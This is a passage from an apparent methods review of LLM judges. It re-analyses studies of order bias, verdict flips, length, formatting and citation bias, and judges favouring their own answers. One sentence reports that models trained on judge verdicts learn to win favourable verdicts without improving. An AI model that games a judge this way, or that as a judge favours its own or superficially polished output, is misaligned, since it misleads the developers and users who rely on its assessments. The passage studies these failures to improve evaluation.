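| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.954 |
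| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.959 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

Like Qwen 3 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash is very consistent when the same comparison is repeated, but the order of the answers strongly biases its verdicts. Most judges changed their verdicts more often on JudgeBench, which has harder questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed theirs less often there, presumably because they could usually tell which answer was correct.

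Kimi K2.5 has almost no order bias, yet it changed its verdict on nearly one pair in ten when the two answers were swapped. Ordinary variation between runs could explain this more simply than a preference for the first answer in some pairs and the second in others, which would cancel out in the average. Over three identical runs, a single Kimi verdict matched the majority 95.7% of the time, which implies that two such runs would differ on roughly 9% of pairs, about as many as changed after a swap. For Qwen 3 8B, two identical runs would differ on about 1% of pairs, against 18.9% after a swap, so the order is responsible for nearly all its changes.

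The size of the order bias is less certain than it appears in the table. The paper defines the bias as the distance between 50% and one position's share of wins, so 0.192 would mean that one position won 69% of the time. But if a judge never calls a tie, changes its verdict on 19% of pairs when the answers are swapped, and always favours the first position on those pairs, its bias is only 0.095. The first position wins both verdicts on 19% of pairs and one of the two on the rest, which is 59.5% of all verdicts.

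For Qwen 3 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, the published bias nearly equals the flip rate. Ties might explain this, but it could also be because the researchers subtracted one position's share of wins from the other's. If so, the favoured position won about 60% of Qwen 3 8B's verdicts, and the order of the judges in the table would stay the same.

### What swapping the answers repairs

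Suppose a judge compares X and Y on 100 questions. On 80 of them it decides by content, picking X 48 times and Y 32 times. On the other 20 it picks whichever answer comes first. If X always comes first, X wins 68 to 32. If the researcher runs both orders and averages the results, each model gets half of the 20 and X wins 58 to 42. Swapping the order removes X's unearned advantage, but it also leaves X's share of wins slightly below the 60% it earned on the 80 questions decided by content.

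Combining a judge's verdicts from both orders can produce a surprisingly good ranking. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small models compare 200 school texts that teachers had already ranked by how easy they were to understand. Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict after a swap on only 22% of pairs, and on the rest it chose whichever text came first. Yet its ranking from both orders combined had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, almost the same as the 0.69 of GPT-5.4-nano, which kept its verdict on 78% of pairs.

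This is possible because judges change their verdicts mostly on texts of similar quality, where mistakes do little damage to a ranking. Across the school texts and a second collection of student essays, a judge's overall consistency was only loosely related to the accuracy of its ranking, with a correlation of 0.56 that could be due to chance. Consistency on the quarter of pairs that were furthest apart had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. This is less reassuring for frontier models, because a comparison of two near-equal models consists mostly of close pairs. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs will matter more in such rankings.

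### What swapping leaves

Swapping the order of the answers does not correct a judge that prefers the worse answer in both orders. JudgeBench allows a rough estimate of how common this is. Llama 3.3 70B was wrong on 33.6% of pairs and changed its verdict after a swap on 25.3%. A judge that changes its verdict is right in one order and wrong in the other, so these changes account for about 13 of the 33.6 percentage points. The other 21 points or so come from pairs where it chose the wrong answer both times, which a researcher using both orders would have recorded as clear wins for the wrong answer. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 gives about 3% of pairs, which is most of its errors.

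Averaging can also hide the bias it is meant to correct. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas with two options each and swapped the letters on the options. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 attempts under each arrangement. Averaged over both arrangements, it chose each option exactly 50% of the time, and a model that chose at random would also average about 50%. Opus mostly gave the same letter under both arrangements on 61% of the dilemmas when run through Anthropic's command-line program, 39% through the company's programming interface, and 22% through that interface with reasoning switched on.

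These were value dilemmas, not comparisons of answers, but the same arithmetic applies to a judge. A 50% win rate for X could mean that the judge found X and Y equally good or that it never really compared them. Readers can tell the difference if the win rate is published with the share of verdicts that flipped when the answers were swapped. A few repeats in the same order are also worth adding, because without them readers can't tell whether a verdict changed because of the order or by chance.

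### The same comparison fifty times

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how often a judge changes its verdict when it repeats the same comparison. The judges were two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. On each of 29 tasks, each judge compared the same two answers 50 times, one written by GPT-4o-mini and the other by GPT-4o. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a task differed from its most common verdict on that task.

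Flip rates varied widely between tasks. The median task had a flip rate of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but about 28% of tasks had a flip rate above 20%. On one reasoning task, GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict was a tie, which it gave in 44% of its attempts. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality as a stress test, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday use. However, answers from two frontier models are often just as close in quality.

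The order of the answers varied at random over the 50 attempts, so the 13.6% flip rate mixes order effects with run-to-run variation. Much of it came from randomness in how a model chooses its words. The flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini at the setting that removes most of that randomness. Two prompts that asked for the same thing in different words also produced different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases.

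The paper also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 72% of tasks. But the letters A and B in its tables probably label the two answers, not their positions, because on many tasks the judge chose the same letter all 50 times even though the order kept changing. Answer A was always GPT-4o-mini's own, so the judge may have preferred its own writing, or its answers may have been better.

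According to Yagubyan, a single verdict matches the majority of 50 verdicts about 87% of the time. Three verdicts match it about 90% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 11. Using 11 verdicts therefore makes the result stable, but not necessarily correct.

Random verdict changes also harm a ranking less than the paper's count of about 14 "incorrect outcomes" per 100 questions suggests. They don't favour either model, but they make leads look smaller. If 13.6% of verdicts flip at random, a model that should win 60% of comparisons wins about 57%, and its lead shrinks from 70 Elo points to about 51. Detecting the smaller lead takes nearly twice as many questions. Where good new questions are available, adding them is a better use of the budget than repeating old ones.

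### When the scores tie and the verdict doesn't

Yagubyan's judges also scored each answer separately on a ten-point scale, again 50 times. The average scores of the two answers to a task differed by 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. When the same judges compared the answers directly, GPT-4o-mini picked a winner by majority on all 29 tasks and GPT-4.1-mini on 26. Yagubyan concludes that pairwise judging exaggerates differences or even creates them.

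That is possible, but the scores could also be too coarse to register a real difference. Both models' answers averaged over 9 out of 10, so neither had much room to score higher. The paper's statistical test can't settle the matter because it measures whether one model's answers scored higher overall. If each model gave the better answer on half the tasks, their overall scores could be equal even though every pair had a clear winner.

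*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. Its judge, GPT-5, could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different ones, so ties were common. The researchers also had it compare 7,000 pairs directly. In 3,662 of them, the separate scores had tied although the reference label favoured one answer. The direct comparison named a winner in 97.9% of these and was 78.5% accurate. Evidently, GPT-5 could often distinguish between answers side by side even when it had given them the same score. But one answer was better in each of these pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how often the judge would pick a winner between two equally good answers.

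Separate scoring and direct comparison may disagree mainly about when to call a tie. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues turned GPT-4's separate scores into verdicts and compared them with its verdicts from direct comparison. When both methods named a winner, they named the same one 97% of the time, but agreement fell to 70% when ties were included. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes a more serious conflict, in which the answer with the lower score wins the direct comparison.

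*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) summarises earlier research on both formats. That research found that direct comparison agrees better with people but is more easily swayed by tone and wordiness, while separate scoring is easier to fool with answers written to trick the judge. A researcher who collects both kinds of judgment can at least see when a win is narrow. If model X beats model Y on the hospital question but both plans score 9, the family would probably do well with either.

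### Changing the answers on purpose

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents free software from RAND, an American research organisation, that tests a judge by altering the answers themselves, which repeats and swaps do not do. A paraphrase or an extra blank line should not change the judge's grade, but a rewrite that makes a good answer break the rubric should. The software also submits identical copies and lets a person inspect each altered answer before the test begins.

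The researchers tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, which graded single answers instead of comparing pairs. The table shows how often the grade matched the expected one in each dataset, averaged over the four judges. PERSUADE contains student essays graded from 1 to 6. HarmBench, on harmful content, and FORTRESS, on threats to security, have mostly yes-or-no grades.

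| What changed | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (identical copies) | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout, in three ways | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Wording, but not meaning | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Meaning, so that the grade should reverse | not tested | 63.3% | 50.0% |

The essay results don't establish Dev and colleagues' conclusion that layout changes disrupt judges' grading more than paraphrases do. The judges matched the expected grade on only 37.5% of unchanged essays, and they did better than that under two of the three layout changes. The low figures seem to reflect a general difficulty in giving the exact grade on a six-point scale. On unchanged essays, the judges missed by 0.4 to 1.1 points on average, and even a near miss counts as a failure.

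Each of these tests also used only ten original answers per set, to limit the cost of calls and manual review. If a judge gets four out of ten right, its true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

The results in the last row are more troubling, since the judges on average did no better than chance on FORTRESS. The altered answers may be partly responsible. GPT-4o-mini wrote them, and it also checked them when Gemini 3 Pro, the intended checker, raised a safety error. However, human reviewers looked at the altered answers and accepted them without edits.

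The most carefully prepared test used 16 records of AI agents at work, from a set called AgentHarm, and Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet as one of the four judges. The software planted a subtle violation of the rubric in each record, and people then corrected its edits in 14 of the 16. Opus caught 11 of the violations, and the other three judges caught 14 each. When the software edited the records to meet the rubric, Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each graded 15 correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly failed some and got 12 right. Opus may be too lenient and Gemini too strict, but with only 16 records, differences of three could easily be due to chance.

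## Length, layout and other surface features that sway a judge

A surface feature is anything about an answer that can change while its content stays the same, such as its length, headings or citation marks. People respond to these features too, sometimes for good reason, since a checklist can be easier to follow than a dense paragraph. A preference for a feature becomes a bias when it is stronger than the feature's usefulness to the reader justifies. To measure a bias, researchers have to separate the effect of the feature from the effect of quality. Studies of length bias conflict largely because they do this in different ways.

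### A correlation suspiciously close to zero

For each of 21 judges, Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict. On MT-Bench the correlations ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0103, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They conclude that length bias is no longer a leading concern with standard pairwise prompts, but warn against extending this conclusion to other prompts and tasks.

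However, if better answers tend to be longer, even an unbiased judge should show some correlation with length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that the better answer is longer in 56% of pairs in the part of LLMBar that uses ordinary answers. LLMBar is a test of 419 answer pairs with the better answer labelled. Suppose MT-Bench is similar, and a judge picks the better answer 85% of the time regardless of length. The judge will pick the longer answer in 0.56 × 0.85 + 0.44 × 0.15 = 54% of pairs. Counting only which answer is longer, that gives a correlation of about 0.08, eight times the highest value in the audit. The correlation would be zero only if the judge had a bias against length that exactly cancelled this effect, and it seems very unlikely that all 21 judges, from nine companies, have such a bias.

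The values are also smaller than chance would normally produce. With 2,391 comparisons, the measured correlation between two unrelated quantities typically differs from zero by more than 0.01. The judges all saw the same pairs, so their results aren't independent, but 21 values this small suggest a fault in the calculation. The researchers showed each pair in both orders. If their program reversed the length difference after the swap but not the verdict, the two orders would cancel out and every judge's correlation would be near zero. This is only a guess, but it could be checked once the team releases the raw verdicts.

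For comparison, *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) describes correlations of up to 0.15 between an answer's length and a judge's score as weak. Neither study's correlation can show how much of the relationship is due to bias, because measuring that requires pairs of answers that differ in length but in nothing else that matters.

### Longer answers with the same content

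Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added a fixed, harmless string of padding to answers from LLMBar. The bias score was 0.547 when the judge was Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for judges in the much stronger MiniMax M2 series, which were less biased but still not neutral.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used two kinds of answer pairs to separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, usually much longer but with no new facts. In another 25, one answer was complete and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that ignores length should call the first kind of pair a tie and choose the complete answer in the second. The last column of the table shows layout preferences, measured on a third set of pairs. Preferences run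 from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning none.

| Judge | Preference for the longer version | Chose the complete answer | Preference for the formatted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the margin of error on a length preference can be as large as 0.28, so only the first two preferences are clear. The paper's table contradicts a passage in its text stating that all five judges preferred the shorter version. The expanded answers may also have been slightly better for some readers, since elaboration can make a fact easier to understand, and no human raters checked these pairs.

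These five judges date from 2024 and 2025. Xu and colleagues tested fifteen, including newer ones. They built answers to factual questions from true and false statements, so they knew how accurate each answer was. They then added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to some answers, regardless of accuracy. Their estimates imply that, between two equally accurate answers, Llama 3.1 8B would choose the one with added clauses about 86% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 61%, Claude Opus 4.8 about 51% and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 38%. The Opus figure comes from a single set of 30 answers.

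The kind of extra text also matters. Xu and colleagues found that obvious filler counted against an answer, but that GPT-4o-mini always chose the elaborated version when two answers had equal content. Zhao and colleagues also found that filler hurt an answer with newer judges. When they added empty length to one of two equivalent answers, each of three judges chose the unpadded answer in at least 92% of comparisons. Judges apparently reward text that looks substantive more than they reward length. Frontier models don't write crude padding, so a test that uses only crude padding could miss the bias that matters in practice.

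The controlled tests suggest that length bias is large in many cheap judges and small in some of the strongest. Choosing a stronger judge is the most dependable remedy, but bias varies even among judges of similar ability, so researchers should test the judge they plan to use.

### Headings, lists and bold text

To test the effect of layout, Soumik wrote the answers to 50 questions once as plain prose and once in markdown, the notation that chatbots use for headings, lists and bold text. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. As the table shows, four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted version. Most of the judges had a much stronger preference for formatting than for length.

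Formatting can help a reader, so Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs themselves to see whether people shared the judges' preference. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. Two raters are too few for a precise figure, but other readers would have to differ greatly from these two to choose the formatted version as often as the judges did.

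The preference for formatting also depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the formatted version every time for mathematics, but for creative writing Gemini's preference fell to +0.25 and Claude's to zero. Headings and lists help readers follow a calculation more than a story, so the judges may have given too much weight to a real advantage.

The simplest remedy is to convert both answers to plain text before the judge sees them. This suits the diary question, where layout matters little. It is riskier for the hospital question, because listing calls in order of urgency may be part of what makes a plan usable. For that question, the researcher could instead give both answers the same layout, provided the conversion doesn't improve one more than the other.

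### Text repeated after the final answer

Some models, after finishing an answer, repeat the last sentence several times or invent a new question and answer that too. Remeli and Hardt (2026) call this echo in *Correct Looks Better*. They discovered its effect while testing whether pairwise verdicts made without an answer key would rank models in the same order as their accuracy.

In about 58% of their comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the verdict. To test whether echo did, they took 500 such pairs, with no echo in either answer, from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. They then added echo to one answer in each pair by appending the question and answer three more times. The judge was OpenAI's o3.

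| Pairs with both answers right or both wrong | Answer A wins |
|---|---|
| No echo | 65% |
| Echo added to A | 29% |
| Echo added to B | 81% |

The instructions asked which answer was more likely to be correct, and the repetition had no bearing on that. On 108 pairs where exactly one answer was right, echo had no clear effect. The gap between A's win rate with echo on A and its win rate with echo on B shrank from 52 percentage points to 7. The margin of error around that 7-point gap includes zero, but it also includes 21 points, so a moderate effect remains possible.

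Echo didn't distort the ranking, because the models that echoed most were usually less accurate. On four of the five tests, the ranking from pairwise verdicts was close to the ranking by accuracy, and adjusting for length and formatting barely changed it. When the researchers kept only the pairs where both answers were right or both were wrong, the ranking still resembled the accuracy ranking, though less closely. So a surface feature can improve a ranking when it correlates with quality.

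Frontier models rarely have this fault. The rate of echo was 97.8% for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B but zero for GPT-4o. The experiment also suggests that a judge mostly follows correctness when it can tell which answer is right, and relies on other cues when it can't. A judge comparing two good answers to the diary question may therefore rely on those cues, although Remeli and Hardt tested only questions with an answer key. Deleting everything after the final answer would remove echo, but it would also hide a fault that a user would notice.

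### Citations and the cost of ignoring them

Zhao and colleagues added the parts of a source display to answers separately to test which ones made GPT-5.5 prefer them. Answers with the full display beat the plain answer in 74.5% of comparisons, and answers with only source titles beat it in 58.8%. Answers with the quoted evidence but no source names never won. GPT-5.5 therefore seems to have responded to the appearance of authority, since the extra text alone put answers at a disadvantage.

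Citations can sway a judge enough to change a ranking. In a small tournament with GPT-5.5 as judge, one system's complete answers scored 66.6 out of 100 without citations and 98.2 with them. Under the two-step method, which removes citations before comparing the answers, the two versions scored 83.0 and 83.2.

Telling a judge to ignore citations takes fewer resources, but strict instructions make it miss real differences between answers. The next table shows how often each judge chose the uncited answer in the 100 pairs where that answer had more complete support. The rows run from the mildest instruction to the strictest.

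| Instruction to the judge | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Ignore citations, length and polish in themselves | 99% | 91% | 82.5% |
| Put correctness first, then completeness | 99% | 71.5% | 79% |
| Call a tie if both final answers are correct | 2% | 11% | 15% |

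The last instruction was deliberately extreme, but the one above it explicitly allowed completeness to break a tie. Even with that instruction, Claude and DeepSeek called ties in more than a fifth of comparisons. A researcher who checked only for citation bias would have concluded that both instructions worked.

The mildest warning gave the best balance. In another 100 pairs, the cited answer was slightly vaguer than the plain one, and people saw almost no difference. Without a warning, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer 50.5% of the time, DeepSeek 24.5% and Claude 10%. With the mildest warning, all three figures fell to zero, while the judges still recognised nearly all the real differences in the table. The paper compares only plain and strict instructions on pairs with identical content, so a researcher should test the mildest warning on such pairs before relying on it.

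Real citations let readers check an answer, a benefit this experiment deliberately removed. For example, a family reading an answer about hip replacements can follow its link to a hospital's own guidance. A judge that can't open the link can't tell whether the source is useful or only there for show.

### Testing remedies on five judges

Soumik also compared a plain prompt with eight remedies, including a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and several ways of combining verdicts. The strongest on MT-Bench was a combination in which the judge fills in a rubric, reasons step by step and sees the pair in both orders, with contradictory verdicts counted as a tie. The table shows how often verdicts matched the labels on 400 MT-Bench pairs and about 200 from LLMBar.

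| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | MT-Bench: step by step | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: plain | LLMBar: step by step | LLMBar: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
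| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

The combined remedy raised agreement for three judges on MT-Bench and lowered it for three on LLMBar. Ties explain part of the difference. Human raters called a tie on 24% of the MT-Bench pairs, so a judge that calls more ties can agree with them more often. Flash's share of ties rose from 4% to 16% under the combined remedy. In LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie is an error. Step-by-step reasoning was the safer choice, since it didn't lower any judge's agreement on either test.

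Soumik's main practical claim is that a cheap judge with the right remedy can outperform a frontier one. Flash with the combined remedy cost about 0.1 cents per comparison, compared with 1.5 cents for Claude Sonnet 4. But Flash's lead over Claude, 71.0% to 69.5%, is well within the margin of error, and current frontier judges are much stronger than either model.

Higher agreement with people did not mean less bias. Under the combined remedy, the preference for longer answers rose in four of the five judges. Claude's agreement improved most, but its length preference went from −0.12 to +0.14 and its layout preference from +0.68 to +0.73. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the layout preference to +0.49 in Claude and +0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no remedy reduced length bias in every judge. The changes are uncertain with so few pairs, but they are a reason to measure bias directly after applying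 a remedy.

A judge's bias does more damage when developers also use its verdicts for training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained this way can get favorable verdicts without being better.

### What a length correction assumes

If no prompt removes the bias, a researcher can try to subtract it afterwards by adding a term for length to the Bradley–Terry model, as the style regressions do. Xu and colleagues proved in July 2026 that this can't work from verdicts alone when the items being ranked are individual answers. Leaving aside the order of presentation, the model is

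$$\ln \frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = (q_i - q_j) + c\,(x_i - x_j)$$

Suppose a judge rates the strength of an answer as *q* + *cx*, where *q* is the answer's quality, *x* is its length and *c* is the bonus the judge gives per unit of length. If a long answer leads a short one by 1 unit of strength and is 1 unit longer, the long answer may be better by 1 with no bonus for length, the two may be equally good with a bonus of 1, or the short answer may be better by 1 with a bonus of 2. All three explanations predict the same verdicts.

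Extra answers don't help, because the quality of each one is also unknown. Adding *δx* to every answer's quality and subtracting *δ* from *c* leaves every prediction unchanged. The researchers checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts. Once they re-estimated the qualities, the model fitted equally well whatever value they chose for *c*, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

Statistical software still returns a value for *c*, because researchers usually build in the assumption that quality and length are unrelated. The correction works when that assumption is true. The researchers had made it true for the answers built from true and false statements, and there the correction helped five cheap judges find the best answers. Llama 3.1 8B identified 82% of the top five with the correction, up from 50%. Most frontier judges already found all five without it.

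When longer answers tend to be better, correcting for length also removes real differences in quality. SummEval is a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, and its longer summaries tend to be better. Across 20 articles, correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries found from 0.52 to 0.43. In simulations, correcting for a surface feature began to do harm once its correlation with quality passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

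LLMBar gave the opposite result. Some of its pairs include a worse answer designed to look attractive. In one group of these pairs, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer in 40% of pairs, although the longer answer was better in only 13%. Correcting for length and format raised its agreement with the labels from 0.58 to 0.86 in that group and from 0.63 to 0.80 in another. On ordinary pairs, agreement hardly changed. Unlike the SummEval correction, however, this one was fitted using the correct labels. The LLMBar figures therefore show that a known bias can be removed, but give little evidence about removing it without labels.

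The proof doesn't apply directly to the Arena or AlpacaEval rankings, because they give each model one score, and a model's answers vary in length from question to question. This variation makes it possible to determine a length coefficient from the data, but the coefficient can still combine bias toward longer answers with their real value.

Xu and colleagues offer two ways to supply the missing information. One is to collect a small set of trusted verdicts, from people or a much stronger judge, and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. In their tests, no harmful correction passed this check when there were ten or more trusted verdicts, though the true rate of harmful corrections could be as high as 6% of answer sets. But even with 40 trusted verdicts, the correction passed in only 59% of the cases where length was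 misleading.

The other way is to write the same content at two lengths and give both versions the same quality score in the statistical model. Any consistent preference between them then measures the judge's bonus for length, and more comparisons make the estimate more precise. For the hospital question, a researcher could write several plans, each in a terse and a wordy version. Someone would still have to confirm that the two versions of each plan are equally useful to the family, because the estimate depends on it.

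## Judges that favour their own answers

In a comparison of frontier models, the strongest available judge is often one of the competitors. Suppose model X judges its own answers against model Y's, with the names hidden, and picks its own 70% of the time. X may be biased, or it may write better answers, in which case an impartial judge would also pick X 70% of the time. Chae and colleagues define self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over other models', a definition that covers both cases. Self-preference distorts a ranking only to the extent that it exceeds what the quality of the answers justifies, and we can't tell from X's win rate how large that excess is.

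In an influential early study using news summaries, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models could recognise their own text, and that the better a model was at this, the more it favoured that text. But Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) that early experiments didn't allow for the possibility that the favoured text really was better. Two studies from 2026 try to separate bias from quality, one by matching answers of equal quality and the other by swapping the judge's answer for another model's.

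### Choosing between equally good answers

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 requests, from cleaning a showerhead to explaining quantum computing. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25, as they did for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (9.25) and Kimi K2 Thinking (9.375), which both suggested tying a bag of vinegar around the showerhead.

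Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. The researchers recorded how often each model chose its own answer both times and subtracted a baseline. To get the baseline, they had the model judge pairs written by two other models, designated one answer in each pair as the target, and recorded how often the model chose it both times.

$$\text{self-preference} = \text{own-choice rate} - \text{baseline}$$

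LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest score, 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229, which means it chose its own answers less than half as often as the baseline. Eight models had clearly positive scores (0.090 or more), nine had negative ones (−0.043 or less), and three were close to zero. By this measure, judges that favour themselves are about as common as judges that favour others.

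### What the baseline fails to remove

The threshold of 0.25 is too small for the precision of the scores. GPT-5-Chat's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average and were within 0.25 of each other for only 48% of answers. Averaging the two scores reduces the error but doesn't make them precise enough for that threshold. Three people also grouped answers by quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic classification on 79.8% of pairs, which is respectable because the researchers had chosen close cases.

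Random scoring errors are a smaller problem than consistent ones, because they make the judge's own answer better than its "equal" in some pairs and worse in others. Moving the threshold from 0 to 0.75 changed LongCat's score only from 0.336 to 0.266, and Claude's stayed between −0.20 and −0.23. A consistent error would arise if GPT-5-Chat and Gemini scored answers too low for something LongCat does well. LongCat's answers would then be better than their supposed equals, and LongCat would be right to choose them.

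Subtracting the baseline can't also remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, though Yang and colleagues say it does. The formula counts every pair of outside answers twice, with each answer as the target once, so whichever answer the judge prefers, for whatever reason, is the target half the time. The baseline therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. For LongCat, that share was about 87%.

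A judge that always picks the longer answer, and also writes the longest answers, would choose its own answer every time. Its baseline would be 0.5, so it would score 0.5 for self-preference even though it ignored who wrote each answer. For LongCat, a better baseline would be how often unrelated judges choose its answers in the same pairs. If they also chose them 74% of the time, LongCat's score would show only that it writes the kind of answer judges like.

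The same arithmetic shows that some models hardly judged at all. Kimi K2 Thinking had a baseline of 0.108, so it gave the same verdict in both orders on only about 22% of pairs. On the rest, it changed its verdict or gave no usable one. When two answers differed by at least 2.5 points, it picked the better one only 51% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 55%. Both are capable models, so a technical fault seems likely, perhaps because the prompt required a single letter from models that reason before answering. Their scores of about −0.10 are therefore poor evidence of how they treat their own answers.

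### Whether stronger judges are more biased

Yang and colleagues call capable judges that favour themselves "Machiavellian" and write that stronger models often have larger self-preference, but their own data give that claim little support. Across the 20 models, the correlation between self-preference and the ability to pick a clearly better answer is about 0.17, which could easily be chance. Of the 13 models that picked the better answer at least 80% of the time, six favoured themselves, four favoured others and three had no strong preference either way. The data do support the weaker claim that a capable judge isn't necessarily fair.

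The paper also suggests that reasoning may increase self-preference, based mainly on results for Qwen3-235B-Thinking that contradict each other. The model's overall score is 0.124, but its scores for the three main types of task are 0.336, 0.466 and 0.540 in one table and 0.86, 0.54 and 0.47 in another. These types cover 86 of the 100 questions, so the overall score could hardly be as low as 0.124 if either table were right.

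### Swapping in another model's mistake

Roytburg and colleagues start with questions that the judge itself got wrong and a rival got right. When the judge compares the two answers, any vote for its own is an error. But a judge that couldn't solve the problem may also be unable to tell which solution is correct. If it guesses, it will vote for its own answer half the time even without any bias.

To measure how much of the voting is guesswork, the researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the rival's correct answer. The question was as hard for the judge as before, but it had written neither answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0% of the vote and other models' wrong answers 42.7%. The difference of 19.3 points is the estimate of its self-preference.

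The next table averages the results across all judges for each test. MATH500 is a set of mathematics problems. AlpacaEval has no answer key, so three other models decided which answer was worse.

| Test | Vote for own wrong or worse answer | Excess over another model's | Judges with a statistically significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 39.4% | 2.0 points | 2 of 11 |
| MMLU | 49.1% | 6.9 points | 7 of 11 |
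| AlpacaEval | 38.4% | 6.6 points | 5 of 8 |

The judges' uncertainty explained almost all the apparent bias on mathematics and most of it on the other two tests, where several judges still favoured their own answers. Across all its tests, the study attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to this uncertainty.

The remaining self-preference was largest in some of the bigger models. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 23.3 points more than for other models' wrong answers, while Llama 3.2 3B voted for its own 12.6 points less. This is better evidence of a link between strength and self-preference than the 20-model comparison. It is still weak, because strong models make few mistakes and the figure for Llama 3.3 70B comes from 58 questions. The judges were also mostly models from 2024, such as Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, and current reasoning models may behave differently.

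A judge might also vote for its own wrong answer because it still evaluates that answer as correct. If the substitute reaches a different wrong answer, the swap removes this reason as well as the judge's own text. The researchers therefore repeated the test using only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. The two largest Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.3 70B still had excesses of 8 to 13 points, averaged over mathematics, coding and MMLU, so evaluating the answer as correct can't fully explain their votes.

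The control works less well for open-ended questions, because it counts two answers as equally bad if both lose to the same rival, even if one is much better than the other. This problem affects the study's re-examination of the 2024 result on news summaries. GPT-4 gave its own weaker summaries a share of the vote 18 to 23 points lower than it gave the substitutes. But the substitutes came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-4 may have preferred them because they were better. The result therefore weakens the 2024 evidence but doesn't show that GPT-4 was impartial.

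### Failures a judge overlooks in its own work

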